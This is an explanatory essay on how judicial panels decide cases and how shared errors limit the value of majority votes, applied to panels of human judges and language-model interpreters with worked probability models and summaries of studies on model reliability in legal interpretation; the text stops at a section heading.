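# Judicial Panels, Dissent and Shared Error: Designing Panels of Human and AI Interpreters

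## What a judicial panel is

A judicial panel is a group of judges who decide a case together by vote. Trial judges mostly sit alone, but appeals go to several judges, and higher courts usually have larger panels. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) traced this practice to a "widely-shared, naive belief" that more judges make better decisions, and complained that legal theory still described judging as solitary work. They thought the belief was mostly sound, as long as each judge is right more often than wrong and the judges do not simply repeat one another's mistakes. Those conditions are hard to check for human judges. They are also a concern for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because rival companies train them on much the same text.

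### One appeal through a three-judge court

The United States has thirteen federal courts of appeals, one level below the Supreme Court. According to *Calendars, Panels, and Assignment of Cases* (Newman and Levy, 2024), they have the final word in 99 percent of federal cases. The U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* allows them to hear cases in panels of three judges. The *Internal Operating Procedures* (2018) of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the U.S. Virgin Islands, specify even the order in which the judges enter the courtroom.

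Suppose a street vendor sues a city over an ordinance that bans newspaper sales on the sidewalk, arguing that the ban violates the constitutional guarantee of free speech. A trial judge rules for the city, and the vendor appeals.

After both sides have filed their written arguments (briefs), the court's clerk assigns the case to three judges, generally at random. Levy's *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* found, however, that assignment was not strictly random in the five courts it covered. The judges have at least four weeks to read the briefs. If any judge wants to hear the lawyers in person, the panel holds an oral argument, usually fifteen minutes a side.

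Afterwards the three judges meet in conference and give their views and tentative votes in reverse order of rank. Suppose the two lower-ranking judges think the ordinance is unconstitutional and the presiding judge disagrees. The presiding judge would normally choose who writes the court's opinion, but because he lost the vote, the higher-ranking of the other two chooses instead.

The author aims to finish a draft within 60 days. She starts from the conference vote but may say so if further study changes her mind. Her two colleagues then have eight days to respond, and silence counts as approval. Once one of them approves, the draft has two of the three votes and becomes the proposed opinion of the court. The presiding judge then has 45 days to write separately, and all three may revise their drafts in response to one another.

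The draft next goes to every active judge of the court, meaning those who have not taken semi-retired "senior" status. They have eight days to ask that the full court take over the case. If too few do, the clerk files the opinion and the court posts it on its website. The other courts of appeals have their own variants. Judicature's *Thirteen Fiefdoms* describes a Seventh Circuit rule requiring a panel to warn all active colleagues before it contradicts another court of appeals on a point of law.

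### Opinions, precedent and the full court

The vendor's case has produced two documents. The *majority opinion* gives the result and the reasons that more than half of the panel accept. The presiding judge's *dissent* explains why he would have decided the other way. Had he agreed that the vendor should win but wanted to give different or additional reasons, he would have written a *concurrence*. (Some courts publish no dissents at all.)

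A majority opinion can become *precedent*, a ruling that later judges must follow. In the Third Circuit, a majority of the panel normally decides whether its opinion will have that status. No later panel may overrule a precedential opinion. Only the full court can, sitting *en banc*, which means with all its active judges. Making an opinion precedential therefore extends the effect of any mistake in it from one set of litigants to every similar case, until the full court corrects it.

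A single vote can decide whether a judicial opinion binds later panels. Judge Stephen Reinhardt died eleven days before his court issued an en banc decision under his name. His vote gave the opinion a majority, which made it binding on all future panels of that court, but only five of the ten surviving members supported it. In an opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the Supreme Court held that a dead judge's vote does not count.

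Full-court review is meant to be rare. A majority of the active judges must vote for it, and the Third Circuit reserves it for keeping the court's decisions uniform and for questions of exceptional importance. *What Are Grand Chambers for?* (2021) lists similar larger formations in courts elsewhere, under names such as "grand chamber" and "plenary".

Dissents help trigger this review. The Third Circuit presumes that an active judge who dissents has also voted for rehearing by the full court. It sends a non-precedential draft to the whole court only if the draft contains a dissent. This arrangement makes sense if disagreement is a sign of difficulty, but it gives no protection when all three judges make the same mistake, because none of them dissents.

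Some constitutional courts instead sit as one body. The nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court hear their cases together, so the outcome does not depend on which three judges were drawn for a case. But no larger group of colleagues can review their decisions. If five of the nine misread the *founding text* (the constitution or charter whose meaning a panel must settle), the misreading stands until the court overrules it or the country amends the text. The same justices also decide case after case, so any blind spots they share recur. Germany's constitutional court divides its work between two senates of eight judges each.

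### Why have several judges

People usually justify judicial panels by saying that several judges make fewer errors than one. The Court of Appeals of Indiana gives a modest version of this argument, that an appeal should be more than one judge's opinion replacing another's. Three judges can make a collective judgment at less cost than a larger panel, and an odd number avoids ties. The argument about errors depends on legal questions having right answers. Kornhauser and Sager accept that they do in most adjudication, but their view requires little metaphysics. An answer can be right by criteria that a community shares, as the score of a pick-up basketball game is.

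A panel can also bring different views to a case. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ex parte Young* that people could sue state officials in federal court for trying to enforce an unconstitutional state law. Congress responded in 1910 by requiring three judges, drawn from two federal courts, to hear such cases. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *3-Judge Federal Court Panels* (2025), Congress believed that three judges would offer more perspective than one trial judge. It largely abandoned these courts in 1976. Kornhauser and Sager describe a stricter kind of representation, in which the panel stands in for a larger group, such as the whole bench, and does well if it reaches the result that group would have reached.

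A panel also protects against a single judge who is corrupt, captured by an outside interest or merely eccentric, because on a panel of three that judge needs a second vote to decide the case. Daily Journal's *How litigant-chosen judges could fix America's broken court system*, an opinion piece, claims this advantage for three-judge panels but doesn't measure it. The protection shrinks if one influence can reach all the members, as a flaw in one company's language model would affect every copy of it.

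These aims can conflict. Kornhauser and Sager point out that if people differ in ability, appointing the most able judges serves accuracy, while picking judges at random from the group they stand for serves faithful representation. A panel that restrains eccentrics by reliably filtering out unusual views will also lose some good readings along with the bad ones.

Panels also look more trustworthy than single judges, whether or not they are. For his doctorate, Reyer Baas interviewed 70 Dutch judges and sat in on their private deliberations (Radboud University, *Contradictions among judges in multi-judge panels aren't self-evident*, 2020). Many told him that rulings by several judges carry more authority. He was less sure that the benefit comes automatically. He compared some deliberations to a family Christmas dinner, where people keep things pleasant and accept each other's assessments too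 quickly.

### Language models as interpreters

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing so that, for any passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. To produce an answer, the software picks one of these, adds it to the passage and repeats. The text that the user supplies is the *prompt*, and one complete answer is a *sample*. Because the picks are partly random, the same prompt can yield different samples. A setting called *temperature* controls how random they are. If, at the decisive word, the model gives "valid" a probability of 60 percent and "void" 40 percent, the software draws at those odds at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the odds become about 69 to 31, and near zero "valid" comes out practically every time. A low temperature makes the answer more consistent but no more likely to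 be correct. The wording of the prompt can also change the answer, even at zero temperature. For example, the model may give a different verdict when asked whether the constitution permits the ordinance than when asked whether the constitution forbids it.

An *AI interpreter* is a language model used to rule on what a legal text means. A panel could consist of several different models, one model run several times, or models and human judges together. As of October 2026, no state is known to have given a language model binding authority to interpret its constitution. Evidence about how such panels behave therefore has to come from tests of models, while evidence about institutions, such as who assigns the opinion and what follows a dissent, has to come from human courts.

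### Competence, independence and shared error

A panel member's *competence* is the probability that the member answers correctly when voting alone. Two members are *independent* if one getting a case wrong doesn't change the probability that the other does too. *Shared error* is members' tendency to be wrong on the same questions.

If two judges each get 80 out of 100 cases right and their errors are independent, the second will be wrong in about a fifth of the 20 cases the first gets wrong, so both will be wrong in about 4. If their errors are perfectly correlated, both will be wrong in the same 20. The middle row of the table shows a case halfway between, where the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

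| Errors of the two judges | Both right | They disagree | Both wrong | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64 | 32 | 4 | 6% |
| Partly shared | 72 | 16 | 12 | 14% |
| Wholly shared | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20% |

Each judge is equally competent in every row, but the value of their agreement changes. With independent errors, an agreed answer is wrong about one time in seventeen, and the 32 disagreements show which cases need another look. With wholly shared errors, the second judge adds nothing, though an onlooker who saw the two agree 100 times out of 100 might feel reassured. Two judges cannot outvote each other. The jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, concerns what a majority vote adds on a panel of three or more.

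Keeping judges apart does not guarantee that their errors are independent. Two judges who have never met may share a mistake because they learned the law from the same textbook, and two language models may share one because their developers used the same documents. Contact between judges can also create shared errors. Baas noted that in the Dutch courts not every judge on a panel attends the hearing, so the opinion of the one who was there carries a little more weight. If the others rely on that judge's account and it is wrong, all three may base their votes on the same mistake.

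Discussion can still be worthwhile. Kornhauser and Sager write that it can show a judge arguments or outcomes she had missed, give her good reason to change her mind, or press her to conform to what her colleagues find acceptable. They assume that the gains outweigh the harm, but admit that they have not shown it. Nearly four decades later, Barry (2023), in *Judging Better Together*, still found the group psychology of judges understudied and called for experiments on judges themselves.

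### The decisions a designer faces

Someone who sets up a panel of interpreters, or wants to judge an existing one, has to settle the following:

1. What counts as a correct reading, and how to test a single interpreter against it.
2. How many members to seat, given what each further vote adds.
3. How to find out whether the members make the same mistakes.
4. Which judges to put together.
5. Whether an AI panel should use several models or repeated runs of one.
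6. How to make AI interpreters differ in ways that reduce shared error.
7. What to do about members who vote tactically and not for the reading they believe.
8. In what order members speak and vote.
9. How large a majority to require.
10. How to keep judges who disagree from staying silent.
11. Whether to publish dissents, and how to keep a defeated but arguable reading available to later panels.

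## Testing a single interpreter

Condorcet's theorem assumes that a question has a correct answer and that each member is more likely than not to find it. Nobody doubts that there is a correct answer to whether the street vendor stood on the sidewalk. But lawyers disagree about questions such as whether a free-speech guarantee protects newspaper sales there, and about whether such questions have correct answers at all.

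### Whether contested questions have right answers

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that legal questions nearly always have a right answer. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he asked judges to find the readings that fit the text, the precedents and the structure of government well enough, and then to choose the one that shows this legal record in its best moral light. No real judge could do all of this, so he imagined a superhuman one called Hercules. Disagreement doesn't refute his view, since people can disagree about a question that has an answer.

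If Dworkin is right, the theorem still applies in full, but nobody can check its second condition, that each judge is right more than half the time. An observer cannot tell a judge who is right in 45 percent of contested cases from one who is right in 55 percent. The difference matters because, when members are independent and each is right less than half the time, a larger panel errs more often than a smaller one.

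Sceptics reply that there is no correct answer beyond what authorized judges decide. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that the Supreme Court was infallible only because it was final. Some legal realists, American lawyers of the early twentieth century who studied what judges did more than the reasons they gave, treated law as a prediction of what courts would do. On this view, the theorem is circular for a final court. The majority's answer is correct because the majority gave it, so the court is always correct whatever its size, and a member's competence is the share of cases in which she votes with the majority. Below the final court, a three-judge panel can still try to reach the answer that the full court would give, and the theorem can help to design a panel that does this well.

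H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a scorer's ruling in a game can be final and still be wrong, because the scorer is trying to apply a rule that exists apart from the ruling. But Hart also thought that legal rules do not settle borderline cases, so judges have to choose. If he was right, the theorem would apply to the easy cases but not to many of the contested ones.

A third position is that an interpretation is correct relative to a stated method, much as the basketball score in Kornhauser and Sager's example is right by the criteria the players share. The interpreter might look for what the words meant to ordinary readers when the country adopted them, what they mean to ordinary readers now, or the purpose of the clause. Once the designer has picked a method, the question is narrower and its answer can sometimes be checked.

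I think this position is the most useful one for a designer, but it requires the members to share a method. If two members of a panel of five apply the original meaning and three apply the present one, they are answering different questions, and the tally of five votes doesn't measure the panel's support for an answer to either. The designer can't use the theorem to choose the method. Even a shared method may not settle the case. Coan and Surden (2025) list "glittering generalities" among the things that make constitutional interpretation distinctive, and people who share a method may still disagree about what a phrase such as "equal protection" means.

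### What to test against

Any test of an interpreter needs an answer key, and for contested legal meaning every available key is a stand-in.

Settled questions are the easiest to use in a test. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models multiple-choice questions with one correct option and a documented legal basis each, and accuracy ranged from 57.7 to 90.5 percent. But most questions that reach a constitutional court don't have a documented answer. The answers to the test questions may also have been in a model's training text. Picking an option is also easier than writing an answer, and when the same models had to write their own, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness.

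Experts can supply answers where no statute or ruling does. But experts differ, and a test should report how much. Three specialists checked the Colombian questions, with only one specialist for most areas of law. The researchers did not measure how often two specialists working separately would have agreed.

Averaging many experts' judgments reduces their individual errors but keeps any error they share. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of criminal sentencing, compared models with the judges' average sentence because nobody knows the correct one. It found that every model was closer to that average than the judges were. Suppose the correct sentence is three years and three judges impose four, five and six. The average is five, so a model that proposes five gets a perfect score despite being two years off, while the judge who imposed four scores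 worse despite being closer to the correct sentence.

If the method is to read words by their ordinary meaning, ordinary people are the natural experts. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested during one oral argument that the most useful approach might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, *Prompting from the bench*, 2025). But a poll can't show how readers in 1791 understood a text, and it ignores precedent and technical legal meanings. If people split 52 to 48, calling the majority's answer "correct" also means very little.

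Later reversal is the test that the legal system runs on itself. It covers only the decisions that someone appealed, and it records what the higher court thought, which helps only if the higher court is the better reader. A final court can only overrule itself. In 1940 the Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that a public school could expel children who refused to salute the flag. Three years later it held the opposite by six to three. Three justices had changed their minds, and two of the other votes in the new majority came from justices who had joined the court in between. Most lawyers today prefer the second answer, but a sceptic would say that the court had changed and the constitution had not. (Some researchers do without an answer key and estimate justices' accuracy from the pattern of their votes, which takes strong assumptions about how justices vote.)

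### Judge Newsom's proposal

The best-known judicial proposal for using language models in interpretation concerns ordinary meaning. Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit made it in two 2024 concurrences.

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a landscaper had installed a ground-level trampoline, and his insurance covered claims arising from "landscaping". The trial court ruled for the insurer and the appeals court affirmed. Judge Newsom joined the majority opinion in full, according to Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Using ChatGPT to Interpret Insurance Policies?*, and wrote separately to ask whether a language model could help courts interpret such words. He had asked models "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" and whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as landscaping, but their answers did not decide the case.

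*United States v. Deleon*, in September, raised the question of whether a robber who threatens someone with a gun has "physically restrained" that person. Newsom asked models about the phrase, then repeated the same query to see how much the answers varied. Greenberg Traurig's *'Sequel' Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024) calls this a "mini experiment". He said again that models should complement the usual tools of interpretation, not replace them.

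His main argument in *Snell* was that models should be good at predicting how ordinary people use words, because they train on everything from Hemingway to gossip magazines and comment threads. The proposal looks stronger when compared with the alternatives. Judges who look for ordinary meaning mostly rely on their own intuition, hypotheticals and dictionaries, and a dictionary may define "physically" and "restrained" without defining the phrase "physically restrained". Surveys take time and money. Newsom also published his questions so that others could repeat the test, which they can't do with a judge's intuition.

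Some evidence also supports him. Purushothama and colleagues, who are critics, report a 2025 study in which Eric Martínez tested GPT-4 on disputes over ordinary meaning from decided US cases. The model agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78 percent of them, and Martínez concluded that models can track lay consensus at least as well as the court does. An error rate of one in five does not by itself rule out a model if the alternative is an unaided judge.

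The weak step is from the training data to the answer. *Speaking of Language* (2026) distinguishes learning how people use words from being able to describe that usage when asked. Native English speakers use "a" and "the" correctly, but few could state the rule. Purushothama and colleagues suspect that a model asked for a definition draws mainly on what people have written *about* words, in dictionaries, textbooks and online discussions. If so, its answer could still be useful, but the quantity of ordinary prose in its training data would not be a reason to trust it.

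Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the broader hope that models will remove judges' subjective choices from interpretation. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour warn in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) that a model can introduce a choice of its own when it settles on one meaning for a term with several legitimate meanings.

### What the tests of models found

*Prompting from the bench* is the most detailed test of the idea. Purushothama and colleagues used 138 short insurance disputes. An earlier team had put these to more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States and collected about 30 answers to each. In one dispute, Steve's policy covers car accessories "while in or on the car", and a minor accident damages his GPS navigator. The question is whether ordinary speakers would call the navigator an accessory.

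The researchers put the same disputes to GPT-4 and 14 publicly released models that anyone can run, from the small and old GPT-2 to versions of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They asked about each dispute in nine ways, without changing the facts. The plain version was "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?" Other versions reversed the options to "no or yes", asked whether John was *not* covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that he was or wasn't, or offered two lettered options in either order. The researchers treated the answer with the higher probability of being the model's first word as its verdict.

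A consistent interpreter would reach the same verdict on all nine versions of the question. That happened in 9 of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute. The figure is a little unfair, because one version asks whether you disagree that John is not covered, which confuses people too. GPT-4 did much better, giving the same verdict on at least seven of the nine versions for 125 of the 138 disputes. But across all the models, the verdicts were unanimous only a third of the time even without the four most troublesome versions. A litigant could try different wordings until one produced the answer he wanted.

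Some models' verdicts hardly changed with the facts. When asked the plain question, six of the 15 models gave the same verdict in at least 127 disputes, including three that gave it in all 138. The table shows five models that had extra training to follow instructions. R² is the share of the variation in people's answers across disputes that the model's probabilities account for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.

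| Model | "Covered" verdicts out of 138, plain question | Best R² with any wording | Match with the human majority at that wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77 | 0.60 | 83% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 59 | 0.52 | 79% |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 75 | 0.27 | 69% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0 | 0.20 | 67% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 131 | 0.06 | 60% |
| Always answering "covered" | 138 | – | 61% |

The last column overstates how often the models agree with the human majority, because the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off between the two verdicts. Even so, GPT-4 disagreed with the majority about one time in six, and a program that always answered "covered" would have matched the majority more often than Gemma did.

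Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) studied the same issue with fewer cases and many more wordings. According to Purushothama and colleagues, Choi had a model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found that verdicts shifted considerably across models and training methods. Some paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so part of the shift may reflect real differences in the question. The nine fixed versions in *Prompting from the bench* avoid most of that problem.

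Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that research has exaggerated how sensitive models are to wording, because rigid scoring marks down correct answers that use a synonym or paraphrase. Rigid scoring explains less of the sensitivity here, where the only possible verdicts are "covered" and "not covered".

A better objection to these results is that the models are old. Most of the 15 had little training beyond reading text and following instructions, and the researchers chose them partly for that reason, to test Newsom's argument about data. In a 2026 follow-up, Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider found that GPT-5 was fairly robust to rewording when it worked through intermediate reasoning before answering, but its answers still didn't match human answers well. So newer models may be more stable, but the gap between a model's reading and an ordinary reader's has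 outlasted at least one generation of models. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) treat reliability and whether the method measures what it claims to as separate problems, so fixing the first doesn't fix the second.

All of these tests score verdicts. Newsom asked models for definitions as well as verdicts, and treated their answers as a complement to the usual tools. The tests are therefore more relevant to a model that votes on a panel, or that a judge asks to settle the question, than to one used like a dictionary.

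In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge by giving it a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied whether the defendant appeared sympathetic and whether the decision under appeal followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges had shown the opposite pattern, while law students had behaved like the model. Posner and Saran rewrote the prompts to try to make GPT-4o act more like a human judge, but this did not work.

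Whether the model or the judges did better depends on one's view of right answers in law. The model was the more competent interpreter if precedent fixes the answer, but the judges were right by definition if the law is whatever authorized judges do. Dworkin's Hercules would want to know whether the sympathetic facts had any moral bearing on the case. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a further experiment, on choosing which jurisdiction's law applies. Models applied the rules without a mistake, while judges were inconsistent. Posner suggested that the models' strength might also be a weakness, since law students apply rules rigidly too, and asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges.

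### Why an average can mislead

Two different kinds of interpreter can score 80 percent. One has an 80 percent chance of being right on every question. The other is always right on 80 questions out of 100 and always wrong on the other 20. Asking each question many times will tell them apart, because the first interpreter's answers vary and the second's never do. If interpreters of the second kind are all wrong on the same 20 questions, adding more of their votes will not correct those mistakes.

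The questions a model gets wrong may be the ones that matter. Suppose a test contains 90 settled questions and 10 contested ones, and a model gets 78 of the settled questions and 2 of the contested ones right. Its competence is 80 percent on the whole test but 20 percent on the contested questions, which are most of what a constitutional court hears.

There are signs of this in the data. Martínez found that GPT-4's agreement with laypeople rose from 78 to 83 percent when he counted only the disputes with a clear lay majority, so it must have been below 78 percent on the rest. A lopsided probability also doesn't show that an answer is safe. In one of the 138 insurance disputes, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of *water*. Only 17 percent of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 gave "covered"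 a probability 0.85 higher than "not covered".

A designer should therefore measure competence on contested questions separately, state which method defines the right answers, and write enough of these questions that a high score is unlikely to come from guessing. With only ten questions, a model that guesses at random will get seven or more right about one time in six.

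## Calculating what a majority vote adds

The same level of competence can come with very different patterns of error, and a majority vote removes only some of these errors. Condorcet's theorem covers the simplest pattern, in which members' errors are independent.

### Condorcet's theorem

A panel with an odd number of members votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each member votes for the answer her own reading supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the theorem two assumptions: all members have the same competence, which is above one half, and their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the panel grows, and the probability approaches 1 as the panel grows without limit.

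The formula adds up every way in which a majority can be right. With three members at a competence of 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, because any of the three could be the one who errs. The total is 0.784. For *k* members of competence *p*,

P(majority right) = Σ C(k, h) × pʰ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʰ, with h running from (k + 1)/2 to k,

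where h is the number of members who are right and C(k, h) is the number of ways to pick h members out of k. At a competence of 0.7 this gives 78.4 percent for three members, 83.7 percent for five and 90.1 percent for nine.

Adding members two at a time shows why a larger panel is more accurate. Two newcomers can change the result only if the old panel split by a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. Suppose two colleagues join a judge sitting alone, and each of the three is right with probability p = 0.7. The newcomers overturn a correct result when she is right and they are both wrong, which happens in 0.7 × 0.09 = 6.3 percent of cases. They correct a wrong result when she is wrong and they are both right, which happens in 0.3 × 0.49 = 14.7 percent. The net gain is 8.4 percentage points. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*,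 gives the general formula for this gain. At every panel size, the ratio of corrected to overturned results is p to 1 − p, or seven to three in this example. But one-vote splits become rarer as the panel grows, so the gains shrink to 5.3 points from three members to five, 3.7 from five to seven and 2.7 from seven to nine.

The claim about very large panels follows from the law of large numbers. Of 1,000 independent members with competence 0.7, about 700 will be right, give or take roughly 30, and a majority needs only 501. By the same reasoning, if competence is below one half, a very large panel will almost certainly be wrong. Even with nine members who are each right 30 percent of the time, the majority is right only 9.9 percent of the time.

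The theorem is famous largely for its results with crowds far larger than any court. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that a majority of 100,000 independent voters, each with a 51 percent chance of being right, would reach the right answer with probability 0.99999999987. They offer this as a reason to distrust the theorem's assumptions. With nine such voters, the majority would be right 52.5 percent of the time, so majority voting adds almost nothing on a court of nine whose members are barely better than chance.

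The benefit of a majority vote also depends on the assumption that members are equally competent. If two judges who are right 60 percent of the time join one who is right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right 79.2 percent of the time, so the litigants would do better with the most competent judge alone. Members may also work less hard on a large panel because each feels less responsible for the result. If moving from five members to nine lowers each member's competence from 70 to 65 percent, the majority's accuracy falls from 83.7 to 82.8 percent, even with independent errors.

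Some constitutional questions have more than two possible readings. For these, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theorem in which the reading with the most votes wins. Members then need only be more likely to pick the correct reading than any particular wrong one. A 40 percent chance of picking the correct reading would be enough if each of two wrong readings had a 30 percent chance of being picked.

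### Three panels with the same correlation

If each member's competence is still 0.7 but the correlation between any two members' errors is 0.4, then out of 1,000 questions two members will both be right on 574, disagree on 252 and both be wrong on 174. With independent errors, they would both be wrong on only 90. These figures fully describe how often two members are right or wrong together, but they do not determine the accuracy of a larger panel, as three models show.

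In Model A, the copying model, all members copy a single signal with probability *c* and otherwise vote independently. The signal is right as often as a member is. It could be a leading treatise that covers only some questions. The correlation between errors equals *c*, so *c* is 0.4 here. The majority of a nine-member panel is then right with probability 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.901, or 82.1 percent. Even if the majority were always right when members voted independently, the panel would reach only 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 = 88 percent.

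In Model B, the difficulty model, each question has its own difficulty, which sets the probability that any given member gets it right. Members then vote independently, without copying each other. The probabilities follow a beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the resulting correlation between members' errors is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). Setting *a* to 1.05 and *b* to 0.45 gives a competence of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.4. Most questions are then fairly easy, but on about a quarter of them a member is more likely to be wrong than right. A majority vote of nine members is right 73.6 percent of the time, and adding more members can't raise that above about 74.6 percent.

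Model C is a cruder difficulty model. Of every 29 questions, 14 are easy and everyone gets them right. On the other 15, each member is right 42 percent of the time. Competence is again 0.7 and the correlation is again 0.4, but larger panels do worse.

| Members | Independent | Model A: copying | Model B: varying difficulty | Model C: easy or hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
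| 3 | 78.4% | 75.0% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.2% | 72.9% | 66.5% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 82.1% | 73.6% | 64.3% |
| Limit | 100% | 88.0% | 74.6% | 48.3% |

On any one question, a very large panel is almost sure to be right if each member is more likely right than wrong, and almost sure to be wrong if the reverse holds. The limit in the last row is therefore the share of questions on which each member is more likely right than wrong. In Model C, that share is 14 out of 29. In the copying model, members are all right on 28 percent of questions, all wrong on 12 percent, and independently right 70 percent of the time on the remaining 60 percent, so the limit is 28 plus 60, or 88 percent.

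So an average correlation does not determine a panel's accuracy. A designer who knew only that members were right 70 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.4, could not tell whether nine members would be more accurate than one. Model C is less contrived than it may look, because a final court that mostly hears cases on which lower courts disagreed has a docket weighted towards hard questions.

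Suppose that discussion before a vote raises the competence of nine independent members from 0.7 to 0.8 but also raises the correlation between their votes from 0 to 0.4. The panel's accuracy rises only from 90.1 to 90.8 percent under the copying model, and it falls to 84.0 percent under the difficulty model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy conjectures that discussion usually improves judgment, but notes that it can also spread misleading evidence or start a cascade in which people follow one another.

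### The effective number of votes

Researchers often express the correlation between a panel's votes as an *effective number of votes*, which is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the panel's votes.

Score a correct vote as 1 and a wrong vote as 0. Each vote has a variance of p(1 − p). If the correlation between any two votes is *r*, each pair has a covariance of r × p(1 − p). The variance of the sum of k votes is the k variances plus the covariances, of which there are k(k − 1) if each pair counts in both orders. Dividing by k² turns the sum into an average:

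variance of the average vote = p(1 − p) × [1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

The average of m independent votes has a variance of p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With nine members and a correlation of 0.4, the formula gives 9/4.2, or about 2.1 independent votes. With three members, it already gives about 1.7. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so at this correlation no panel is worth more than 2.5 independent votes.

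The formula shows how much the average vote varies, which is useful to someone who wants to read a 7–2 split as a measure of confidence, but it does not show how often the majority is right. Nine members have 2.1 effective votes in all three models above, yet their accuracy ranges from 64.3 to 82.1 percent. The copying panel is even more accurate than three fully independent members, who reach 78.4 percent.

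The ceiling can mislead as well. Suppose members are always right on a third of questions and right 55 percent of the time on the rest. Competence is again 0.7, the correlation is about 0.21, and the effective number of votes can never exceed 4.7. But members lean the right way on every question, so a large enough panel would almost never be wrong. (It would need to be very large. Nine members reach 74.8 percent.)

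### How far pairwise correlation can mislead

The three models are only examples. Kaniovski asked how good or bad a panel could possibly be, given its members' competence and the correlation between each pair. For three members with a competence of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.2, he found that the majority could be right anywhere from 70 to 90 percent of the time. Independent members would manage 84.4 percent, so a positively correlated panel can do better than an independent one. His two extreme cases look like this over 100 questions:

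| Members who are right | Worst panel | Best panel |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 55 | 45 |
| Two | 15 | 45 |
| One | 30 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 10 |
| **Majority right** | **70** | **90** |

In both the best and the worst panel, each of the three members is wrong 25 times, for a total of 75 wrong votes. In the best panel, 45 of these are lone votes against a correct majority, and the other 30 are on ten questions that all three members get wrong. In the worst panel, 60 of the wrong votes come in pairs on 30 questions, and each pair outvotes the member who is right.

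The worst panel's errors all come with a correct dissent that outsiders can see, while the best panel's errors are all unanimous. A rule like the Third Circuit's, which treats a dissent as a vote for rehearing, would therefore flag every error by the worst panel but none by the best.

To get a single figure from this range, one must assume how three or more members err together. If correlations exist only between pairs, the majority in this example is right 78.8 percent of the time. If the votes are as unpredictable as the known figures allow, it is right 80.4 percent of the time. If they are as close as possible to independent, it is right 84.4 percent of the time, the same as with zero correlation. Kaniovski proved that this equality also holds for larger panels of equally competent members that decide by simple majority.

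His pairs-only model also shows that enlarging a correlated panel can lower its accuracy before raising it. With a competence of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.28, his formula gives 81.5 percent for three members, 81.3 percent for five and 82.2 percent for seven. The decline can also last longer. With a competence of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.2, accuracy falls from 73.4 percent with three members to 70.5 percent with nine, barely above the 70 percent of a single judge.

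Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, explain that this model permits only small correlations, at most 2/(k − 1) for a panel of k members and sometimes closer to half that. For nine members, the limit is at most 0.25, so the model cannot describe the nine-member panels with a correlation of 0.4 discussed above. Because the limit shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, the model's eventual recovery is weak evidence about large panels whose members continue to share errors.

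The 2026 paper extends the model to members who learn over time. They start out independent and become more competent, but they also drift towards consensus, driven by their confidence in one another. With the paper's baseline settings, panels of three or five end up less accurate than one person learning alone, and only panels of seven or more can be more accurate. These settings are assumptions, not measurements of any court, but the possible loss of accuracy matters for judges who sit together for decades.

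### When errors wash out

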